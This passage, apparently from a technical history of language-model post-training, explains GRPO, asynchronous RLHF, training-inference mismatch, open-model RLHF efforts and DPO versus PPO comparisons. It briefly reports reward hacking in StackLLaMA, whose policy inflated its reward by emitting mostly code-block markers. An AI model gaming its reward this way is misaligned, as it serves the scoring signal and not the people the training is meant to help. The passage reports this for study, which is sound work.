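| 1 | 1 − 3.67 = −2.67 | −2 / 1.87 = −1.07 |
| 2 | 2 − 3.33 = −1.33 | −1 / 1.87 = −0.53 |
| 3 | 3 − 3.00 = 0 | 0 / 1.87 = 0 |
| 6 | 6 − 2.00 = 4.00 | 3 / 1.87 = 1.60 |

Within one group, the two columns differ only by a constant factor, but that factor varies from group to group. If the rewards were 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.3, the gaps and the leave-one-out advantages would be a tenth as large, while the GRPO advantages would not change. This can be a weakness with a learned reward, because gaps that small may be only error in the reward model, which GRPO would then magnify.

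GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is more attractive when successes are rare. If one answer in 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, that answer's advantage is 1 under leave-one-out and 3.87 under GRPO. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) defends the normalisation because it preserves a usable signal when rewards are sparse.

Dropping the value model cuts the memory needed for 7-billion-parameter models from 252 GB to 140 GB. The reduction matters more for larger models. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), whose model was also trained with GRPO, a value model is typically the same size as the policy. A value model the size of DeepSeek's R1, which has 671 billion parameters, would need about 10,700 GB at 16 bytes per parameter. Lambert notes that many developers who train on checkable rewards also turn off the KL penalty, so they need no reference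 model. If a program does the checking, they need no reward model either, and the memory needed falls to 112 GB, the same as for SFT.

The simpler method did better than PPO in an experiment by Ahmadian and colleagues. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 judge the output against human-written summaries. PPO won 67.6% of the time, and leave-one-out REINFORCE with four answers per prompt won 77.9%. Some of that ten-point lead came from the extra answers. REINFORCE with one answer per prompt and a running average of past rewards as its baseline won 70.7%.

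On Anthropic's dialogue data with Llama-7B, the gap was 32 points, which looks too large to be a fair measure of the algorithms. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, against about 61 for the leave-one-out method, so the PPO run had probably gone wrong. That is some evidence that PPO is hard to tune, but little evidence of how a well-tuned run would have done.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's starting point. PPO's methods for reducing noise were designed for policies that start out behaving randomly. After pretraining and SFT, a language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are already steadier. They did not test tasks that give rewards partway through an answer, where a value model might be more useful.

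### Generating and training at the same time

Neither method reduces the time the policy spends generating answers. In Hu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter benchmark, a step took 471 seconds. For the first 263 seconds, four GPUs generated answers while the 12 GPUs holding the other models were mostly idle. The four generating GPUs were then idle for the rest of the step. If the two groups could work at the same time, the step would take roughly 265 seconds.

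Asynchronous training is designed to achieve this overlap, and Noukhovitch and colleagues applied it to RLHF in 2024. One group of GPUs keeps generating answers while another trains on earlier ones and sends the first group updated parameters from time to time. The drawback is that the training answers are stale, because they come from an older version of the policy than the one being trained.

PPO's ratio partly corrects for the delay, because it compares a token's current probability with its probability under the older version of the model. As the delay grows, the ratios move further from 1 and clipping starts to affect the update again. Correcting for a whole answer is harder, because the tokens' ratios multiply. If each ratio in a 1,000-token answer is 1% too high, the product is too high by a factor of about 21,000, so a few long answers could outweigh the rest of the batch.

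Other systems avoid stale answers by running each stage in turn on the same GPUs. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) describes this as the arrangement in mainstream frameworks such as veRL. Sharing GPUs also avoids copying parameters between machines. Copying a 70-billion-parameter policy means moving 140 GB after each round of training, which Sheng and colleagues say can take up to 36.4% of a step. But the shared GPUs still have to wait for the longest answer to finish before they can start the next stage.

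### When the two engines disagree

Even a system that never uses stale answers may train on slightly wrong probabilities. Developers generate answers with one program, such as vLLM, and train the model with another, such as Nvidia's Megatron. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can give the same token different probabilities, even with identical parameters, because they do the arithmetic differently.

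The order of addition alone can change a result. In the standard 16-bit format, whole numbers above 2,048 go up in steps of two, so the sum of 2,048 and 1 rounds back to 2,048, and adding another 1 does the same. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, which brings the total to 2,050. A language model does billions of such sums for every token.

Most of the resulting differences are small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) documents cases where the two engines disagreed about which token was most likely. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny difference can change which subnetworks the model picks, so the rest of the calculation uses different parameters.

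The generation engine samples answers from a slightly different policy than the one the training engine computes. This mismatch is easy to overlook because, if the training engine recalculates each answer's probabilities before the first update, PPO's ratio starts at exactly 1 and the samples appear to be on-policy.

The usual correction is to multiply each token's contribution by another ratio, the training engine's probability for that token divided by the generation engine's. If the training engine gives a token 0.18 and the generation engine gave it 0.20, the system multiplies its contribution by 0.9. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that this ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the chance of having reached that point in the answer. Correcting the whole path would again require multiplying ratios across tokens, which becomes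 unmanageable for long answers. Lambert's lecture covers two other remedies: capping the ratios, and routing replay, in which the trainer reuses the subnetwork choices made during generation.

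## Open models and the capability they lacked, 2022 and 2023

When OpenAI described InstructGPT in early 2022, groups outside the large AI companies could not simply repeat the work because they lacked a base model as capable as OpenAI's, human data covering a wide range of requests, and enough GPUs to run PPO on a large model. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* said the process had to start from a model that responds well to varied instructions, but did not clearly identify one.

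### Which models lose from RLHF

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had evidence that the effect of RLHF depended on model size. They trained models of up to 52 billion parameters with RLHF and compared them with the originals on standard tests, such as trivia, school science questions and choosing the most likely continuation of a scene. In a zero-shot test the model is given only the question, while in a few-shot test it is first given some solved examples.

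Bai and colleagues report that after RLHF, the small models got worse on a wide range of tests, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and did about as well as before on few-shot ones. RLHF may have helped the large models mainly to understand what a question required, which the solved examples in few-shot tests would also have shown them. Similarly, among models that had already specialised in Python, small ones wrote fewer correct programs after RLHF and large ones wrote more, though the gain was modest and a good prompt worked slightly better. The team left out its 3-billion-parameter Python model because they had trouble keeping its training stable.

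The researchers warned that alignment work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also acknowledged that the data in their comparison may have suited large models better, because models with 52 billion parameters had written the replies that people judged.

### First attempts on open models

In 2022, Meta's OPT and BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, were open models with versions as large as GPT-3, at about 175 billion parameters. But PPO with four models of that size needs about 6,300 GB of memory before storing any activations. CarperAI, a research group that set out to reproduce RLHF openly, worked with smaller models, including GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), both from the grassroots group EleutherAI.

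CarperAI wrote trlX, a software library for RLHF. An early walk-through, Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, used it to repeat OpenAI's summarisation project with GPT-J and the comparisons OpenAI had released. After PPO, the model's ROUGE score was lower than the SFT model's, as in OpenAI's project. ROUGE measures overlap with human-written summaries, which PPO was not training the model to resemble, so the drop is weak evidence about quality.

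In *trlX*, Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 160 million to 20 billion parameters on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. At every size, people preferred the PPO model's replies to the SFT model's at least 60% of the time. On Reddit summaries, the win rate was above 70% for the models with 6 and 20 billion parameters.

So a weak base model did not stop PPO from improving on SFT. But the improvement was relative to a poor starting point, since the smallest model could answer only about 1% of trivia questions. Averaging the six standard tests that Havrilla and colleagues ran on the dialogue models gives these scores:

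| Parameters | Base model | SFT | SFT, then PPO | PPO without SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 23.0% | 22.5% | 22.5% | not feasible |
| 1.4 billion | 32.5% | 28.8% | 28.9% | not feasible |
| 6.9 billion | 40.7% | 33.5% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| 20 billion | 48.5% | 37.8% | 38.3% | 46.8% |

SFT caused nearly all of the loss, and PPO hardly changed it. The 20-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA, a trivia test, fell from 25.9% to 4.1% after SFT, but only to 22.7% after PPO alone. The larger models lost more, partly because the smallest scored so low to begin with. Anthropic had found the reverse, but it had skipped SFT on written demonstrations, so the two results do not really conflict.

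Havrilla and colleagues concluded that the alignment tax comes mainly from SFT, but their data is weak support for a general rule. For SFT they used the preferred replies in Anthropic's dialogues. A language model had written those replies, so the open models were learning to imitate another company's chatbot.

PPO without SFT worked only on the two larger models. It did not raise the reward of the smaller ones, presumably because they seldom produced a reply worth reinforcing. This result is the clearest sign in these experiments of the capability that open groups lacked.

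Memory was easier to deal with. On a simple task, Havrilla and colleagues could freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering the best reward it reached, and the policy and reference model could then share the frozen layers. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices added to them. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters to 0.03% of the original and memory use to a third. With both methods, one consumer GPU was enough to run RLHF on a medium-sized model.

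### Copying ChatGPT

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Wolfe writes in *The History of Open-Source LLMs* that open researchers finally had powerful base models to fine-tune. Many used answers from closed models as training data. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA on 52,000 examples with answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT, and reported that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge.

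Alpaca and Vicuna used only SFT. But OpenAI had used PPO to train the models that wrote the answers in their training data, so both projects got some of the benefit of preference training without collecting any comparisons.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how well language models could imitate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of other people's exchanges with ChatGPT, including about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which system had written which answer. They rated around 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

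Tests of ability gave a very different result. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Broad imitation lowered the scores, and adding more imitation data did not improve general knowledge or programming either. It did bring the models' style closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model each explained how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's explanation was mostly right, but the imitation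 model's was entirely wrong. Crowdworkers who lacked the relevant knowledge or the time to check could easily miss the errors.

Gudibande and colleagues argued that the gap came from the base models. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters helped more than adding imitation data, and they advised open groups to build better base models. Two points weaken the claim that imitation copies style but not ability. Some of the drop in scores may reflect format, since the researchers blamed a mismatch between the conversational training data and the tests. The narrow training also worked, so the failure was in copying everything at once from a small sample. They acknowledged that they had not tried using ChatGPT's judgments for RLHF.

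Later results support the advice more than the title. In Ren and colleagues' 2026 experiments, for example, strong base models learned much more than weak ones from the same kind of SFT.

### What a thousand examples can do

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from the same view of pretraining but reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough to align it.

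"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" (2023) describes fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. The researchers chose 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote or adapted the other 250 themselves. Crowdworkers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 65% of the time against text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale, while adding more examples of the same kind made little difference.

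This is good evidence that careful selection can beat volume, but weaker evidence that SFT makes preference training unnecessary. The percentages include ties, so GPT-4's answer was strictly better 57% of the time and Claude's 54%, and both models had gone through reinforcement learning on human or AI feedback. The opponents also had different base models, so the effect of the training method can't be isolated. A direct test would have compared LIMA with a version of it that had also gone through RLHF. The prompts may also have helped LIMA. One group of the researchers wrote 200 of the training prompts and another wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and they admit significant contact between the groups.

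In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested specific skills instead of measuring human preference. They found that performance across Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models kept rising as a power law in the number of fine-tuning examples, and that the models could also learn to use new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), the results of Raghavendra and colleagues show that format and style level off after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving. This would explain why LIMA did so well with crowdworkers, who compared whole answers rather than scoring particular skills.

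Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that Zhou and colleagues never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", which left critics free to choose definitions under which the hypothesis fails. It proposes measuring how long a program must be to reach a given performance with a model's help. By this measure, post-training allows far shorter programs to reach the same strong performance. The base model already has the ability in some sense, but getting it out takes much more information than it does after post-training.

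In the 2026 work on corrupted SFT, a minimal amount of SFT was enough to teach a 1-billion-parameter model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. The rewards came from checkable outcomes, so the experiments do not show that rewards learned from preferences would have the same effect.

### The full recipe on LLaMA

Other groups tried to supply the missing preference data. OpenAssistant recruited volunteers to write conversations and rank replies, and released the results publicly. Meta later used a small reward model from the project as a baseline. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the OpenAssistant model picked the reply that annotators had preferred 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance, while Meta's reward model did so 63.2% of the time. Meta's model had the advantage of being trained on judgments from the same source, but it also did better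 on Anthropic's helpfulness data, by 72.0% to 67.7%.

Hugging Face's StackLLaMA took its preferences from votes on Stack Exchange, treating the higher-scoring of two answers to a question as the preferred one. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* covers all three steps: SFT on questions and answers, a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, and PPO. By its estimate, storing the frozen parameters in 8 bits and training only LoRA matrices reduces memory use to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 GB per billion parameters, or less than 10 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

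Small groups could therefore run the whole recipe by spring 2023, but running it well was harder. *StackLlama* says the released model came after many experiments and failed runs. Sometimes the reward jumped while the policy wrote little except the mark that opens a block of code, because answers containing code usually got more votes. The team expected the KL penalty to prevent this in general. It also said that a real project would still need to compare the model with others, so StackLLaMA is evidence that the recipe would run, but not that it made LLaMA a better assistant.

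### Llama 2-Chat

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2-Chat, an open model built with a much larger budget. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 68.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 70.0 for GPT-3.5, and 56.8 against 57.1 on grade-school mathematics. It was far behind at programming, scoring 29.9 against 48.1.

Like LIMA, the team favored a small set of good examples. It set aside millions of examples from other datasets, found that fewer but better ones gave notably better results, and stopped collecting at 27,540. When the researchers checked 180 of these by hand, the SFT model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', so they moved the annotation effort to comparing answers.

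Annotators made 1,418,091 of these, more than eight times as many as in Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated the difference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". The reward model's loss used that rating as a margin, m:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser) − m)

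If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1. Training therefore pushes the scores of clearly different answers further apart than those of similar ones.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because it expected a single model to have trouble with the conflict Anthropic had found between the two goals. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or if that score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's own helpfulness data, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they had rated one answer significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they could hardly choose.

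Meta received new comparisons every week and used them to train five successive versions of the policy, RLHF-V1 to V5. Until V4, the only method was rejection sampling. The 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the policy trained on the selected answers much as in SFT. The smaller models trained on the large model's selected answers. From then on, Meta also ran PPO after rejection sampling, for 200 to 400 steps. At about 330 seconds a step, PPO took 18 to 37 hours for the largest model.

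V3 learned only from V2's answers and got worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data, which it says fixed the problem, though it gives no figures.

Meta tracked progress by the share of prompts on which its model beat ChatGPT. Its own reward models scored Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after V3. Because those reward models had also guided the training, Meta also used GPT-4 as a judge, and the latest version's lead shrank but its win rate stayed above 60%. Human raters gave it a narrower lead. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The prompts included no reasoning or programming, and the base model was weakest at programming.

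Many of the researchers initially expected to prefer supervised examples, which give the model more information per annotation. They came to think reinforcement learning was highly effective for the money and time it took. They argued that annotators vary widely in writing skill, so supervised fine-tuning teaches the model their bad answers along with the good ones. People differ less when they compare answers. The reward model soon learned to give the worst answers low scores, and those answers became rarer over successive versions.

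The comparison behind this claim is uneven, as it was in OpenAI's summarisation project. Meta collected more than 50 comparisons for every example, and did not test what the same effort would have achieved with more or better examples. "Reinforcement learning" is also a broad term here, because Meta trained the policy on selected samples before it introduced PPO. The results support learning a reward from comparisons and applying it to the model's own answers, but they provide less evidence about whether PPO was needed.

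### Stronger base models

Meta released Llama 2-Chat's parameters but not the preference comparisons used to train it, so other groups had a strong base model and still had to find preference data. Later in 2023, the Zephyr and Tülu 2 projects trained open models on comparisons using DPO, which takes less compute than PPO.

Base models continued to improve. In 2026 Chang and colleagues at Amazon started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time. After SFT, they ran seven stages of reinforcement learning on 8 to 32 servers, using open-source training software from the group that had released the base model.

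## Direct preference optimisation and the dispute over online training, 2023 and 2024

PPO has to keep sampling answers because nobody can compute Z, the normalising sum in the formula for the optimal policy. In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford University showed that developers can train towards the same optimum without knowing Z. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the last stage almost as simple as SFT, and it let groups with modest hardware train on preferences. Researchers spent much of the next year debating whether DPO's results were worse than PPO's and, if so, by how much.

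### From the optimum to a loss

In the optimal policy, each answer's probability is its reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

reward = β × log(optimal probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

The optimal policy therefore determines the rewards up to an additive constant. In the earlier example with three answers and β = 1, the optimal policy changed the probabilities from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z, which is 0.77, to each gives the rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

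For a real prompt Z is still unknown. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × log(policy(A) / reference(A)) − β × log(policy(B) / reference(B)))

Everything on the right is a probability that one of the two language models can calculate. Rafailov and colleagues then fit this formula to people's recorded choices, just as others fit a reward model:

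loss = −log sigmoid(β × log(policy(winner) / reference(winner)) − β × log(policy(loser) / reference(loser)))

Rafailov et al. call β × log(policy / reference) the implicit reward, because the policy also serves as the reward model. They prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt.

### One pair, worked through

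This example uses β = 0.1. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are 0 and the predicted chance of the recorded choice is 50%. The table shows two ways training might change the probabilities.

| Winner's probability | Loser's probability | Winner's implicit reward | Loser's implicit reward | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
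| Doubled | Halved | 0.069 | −0.069 | 0.139 | 0.626 |
| Halved | Cut to an eighth | −0.069 | −0.208 | 0.139 | 0.626 |

A gap of 0.139 means a predicted chance of 53.5%. A gap of 1 raises that to 73%, but it requires the winner's probability relative to the loser's to grow by a factor of about 22,000. If both answers have 200 tokens, this takes only a 2.5% increase in the probability of each of the winner's tokens and a 2.5% decrease for each of the loser's.

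Each pair's effect on the update is weighted by β × (1 − the predicted probability of the recorded choice). A pair therefore counts most when the policy ranks it wrongly and very little when the policy already ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs no reward model or value model, and no text generation during training. With 7-billion-parameter models, the policy and the reference model take about 126 GB of memory before activations, half what PPO needs. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert writes that the loss adds only four to six lines of code to standard training software.

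When direct preference optimisation uses a fixed set of recorded answer pairs, the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it learns to write during training. The recorded pairs usually come from other models or from an earlier version of the policy. If the policy develops a bad habit that appears in none of the recorded answers, the loss does not discourage it.

In the last row of the table, the preferred answer has become half as likely, yet the loss is the same as in the row above because it depends only on the gap. This drop in probability also happens in practice, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones, such as answers with the opposite meaning. The catastrophic case can occur even when the training data is a single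 prompt with one-word answers. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers also fell sharply on test data.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of how DPO can go wrong. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. The data contains one comparison, which the first answer wins against the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer's probability is zero, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises it. PPO would never settle on that policy, because its KL penalty would be infinite. PPO's penalty applies to every answer the policy generates, while β in DPO's loss acts only on answers in the data.

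The example is exaggerated, because real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Xu and colleagues saw a milder version in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, where DPO raised an answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though the answer was missing from the data.

### How open groups took it up

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to those from PPO 58% of the time. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the team had no useful PPO baseline because the public PPO model they tried did no better than an untrained one. The results showed that DPO worked, but not whether a well-tuned PPO would have beaten it.

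Zephyr, a model from Hugging Face, made DPO popular. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built it by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a strong open base model, on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. For each of 64,000 prompts, the highest-rated of four answers was the winner and a random one of the other three was the loser. Training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s. When they tried DPO on the base model without SFT, it learned nothing useful from the comparisons.

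On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10, Zephyr scored 7.34 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat scored 6.86. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons for its model, while Zephyr used none. But the result overstates Zephyr's ability, because GPT-4 had also rated Zephyr's training data, and Zephyr was much weaker than commercial models at mathematics and programming. The team also left safety out of the project.

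Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Camels in a Changing Climate* that DPO could work on large models, which many people still doubted. They applied it to Tülu 2, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built on Llama 2. They copied Zephyr's settings, including an unusually low learning rate (the size of each update), and the 70-billion-parameter run was stable, taking about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, Google's AI hardware. DPO raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, another test with GPT-4 as judge, from 86.6% to 95.1%. The model's scores on general knowledge and programming barely changed, but its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in many languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8.

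Lambert, who worked on Tülu 2, was cautious about the result. He had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it without success. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gave DPO much stronger support. Meta had used PPO in the last rounds of Llama 2-Chat and tried it again for Llama 3, but chose DPO because it needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length.

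Meta, however, used DPO somewhat differently from its inventors. It trained in rounds, each mainly using the latest human comparisons of answers from the best models of earlier rounds. It also added the ordinary next-token loss on the preferred answers to stop their probability from falling. Meta's choice of DPO is good evidence that its loss works, but little evidence about whether training on a fixed set of old answers does.

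### The case for PPO

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, suspected that PPO had lost earlier comparisons because researchers had set it up badly. They trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model on APPS, a collection of programming problems, using test results as the reward. After SFT, the model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. A basic PPO run with batches of 64 answers reduced that to 18.0%. Rescaling the advantages within each batch brought it back to 38.1%, much larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Differences in PPO setup may therefore explain why published comparisons disagree so much.

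With this setup, PPO beat DPO on every task tested. The table gives some of the results. "Iterated DPO" means several rounds of DPO on newly generated answers, and the helpfulness scores come from a separate evaluation model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterated DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, Llama 2 7B | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Helpfulness, same models | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
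| Introductory APPS problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests problems, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

DPO scored 55.4% on safety when applied to a model fine-tuned only on Alpaca's general instructions. Fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the preference dataset first raised the score to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO reached 99.5% starting directly from the Alpaca model. These results are the clearest evidence in the study that DPO performs worse when the recorded answers differ from what the policy generates.

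The programming results are the most striking but the least relevant to human preferences, because PPO's reward came from tests that scored each new program exactly. On CodeContests, DPO used correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Even iterated DPO on APPS relied on other people's programs for the hardest problems, because it took the preferred program from the dataset whenever the model had failed to write a correct one, which happened for many prompts.

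Anthropic's dialogue data is a better test of learning from preferences, and PPO had a moderate lead on it. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. When PPO was compared with iterated DPO, the figures were 36% and 28%.

### How much the algorithm matters

A developer choosing between the methods also needs to know whether the effort of running PPO would be better spent on something else. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 after SFT and changed one part of the preference stage at a time. They averaged the scores from 11 tests covering knowledge, reasoning, programming, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

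| Preference training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 56.8 |
| DPO on the worst of 14 datasets | 51.5 |
| DPO on the best dataset, UltraFeedback | 61.0 |
| PPO on UltraFeedback | 62.2 |
| The same, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | 62.8 |
| The same, with more mathematics and programming prompts | 62.4 |

The choice of data changed the average score by 9.5 points, compared with 1.2 for the choice of algorithm. PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets when both methods used the same labelled comparisons. Its lead on Anthropic's human comparisons was 0.1. PPO did better at programming (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), and worse at truthfulness (by 2.5). Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely to write out their steps on mathematics problems, which may account for some of the gain in reasoning.

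Enlarging the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters made it much better at picking the best of 16 answers, but added only 0.6 points after PPO, mostly in grade-school mathematics. Another advantage of PPO is that it can train on prompts for which nobody has compared answers. With prompts from the mathematics test's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO raised the score on that test from 46% after SFT to 62%. A broader mixture of extra prompts did not help overall.

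This is close to the best case for DPO. PPO won consistently, but by less than a developer could gain from better data, and generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. The team cut a run from 60 hours to 12 by generating answers for 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still updating the policy on 64 answers at a time. Later updates in each batch therefore used answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1. This drop roughly equals PPO's average lead over DPO, which suggests that much of the lead depended on using answers from the current policy.

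### The same loss on old and new answers

PPO and DPO differ in both their loss and the source of the answers they train on. To separate these two factors, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the same loss for online and offline training. This was IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. The offline version trained on recorded pairs of answers, while the online version trained on pairs newly generated by the current policy and ranked by a preference model.

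The Google DeepMind team used an 11-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. This model relabelled four public datasets, and both the online and offline versions started from its labels. The online version's preference model learned from the same labels, so it had no extra information about the judge's preferences. The online version still produced better policies at a given KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best policies were better than the offline version's best on all four datasets. The offline version had the advantage of a search over several settings, while the online version used one set throughout.

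Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations:

1. Online training covers more varied answers. The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained offline on the result. Performance hardly improved on three of the datasets, although the same pairs in their original order reproduce the online run. On the fourth, conversations from Chatbot Arena, shuffled pairs did almost as well as online training.
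2. The recorded answers are too poor. Training offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which was very good, improved the SFT model only slightly.
3. A separate preference model is better at telling good answers from bad. It was, but offline policies that ranked recorded pairs more accurately did not write better answers. Online policies ranked those pairs no better than chance and wrote the best answers of all.
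4. The fault lies in losses that contrast a winner with a loser. Ordinary SFT on the winners alone still left a gap on most datasets. With this loss, however, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training, so variety explains more of the gap.
5. Larger policies would not need online training. The gap shrank as policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, but slowly.

Offline training did improve when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model. This fits the results of the shuffling test. If the policy would write either answer in a recorded pair only once in a billion attempts, making the worse one even rarer changes almost nothing that a user will see. In online training, the policy is likely to write either answer, so each update changes its behaviour directly. A shuffled dataset contains the same pairs but presents most of them too early or too late,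 when the policy is unlikely to write them. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs need not match the current policy exactly.

The models were small by the standards of 2024, and a model made the judgments instead of people. The team expected the pattern to hold for DPO but did not test this in these experiments.

### Iterated DPO

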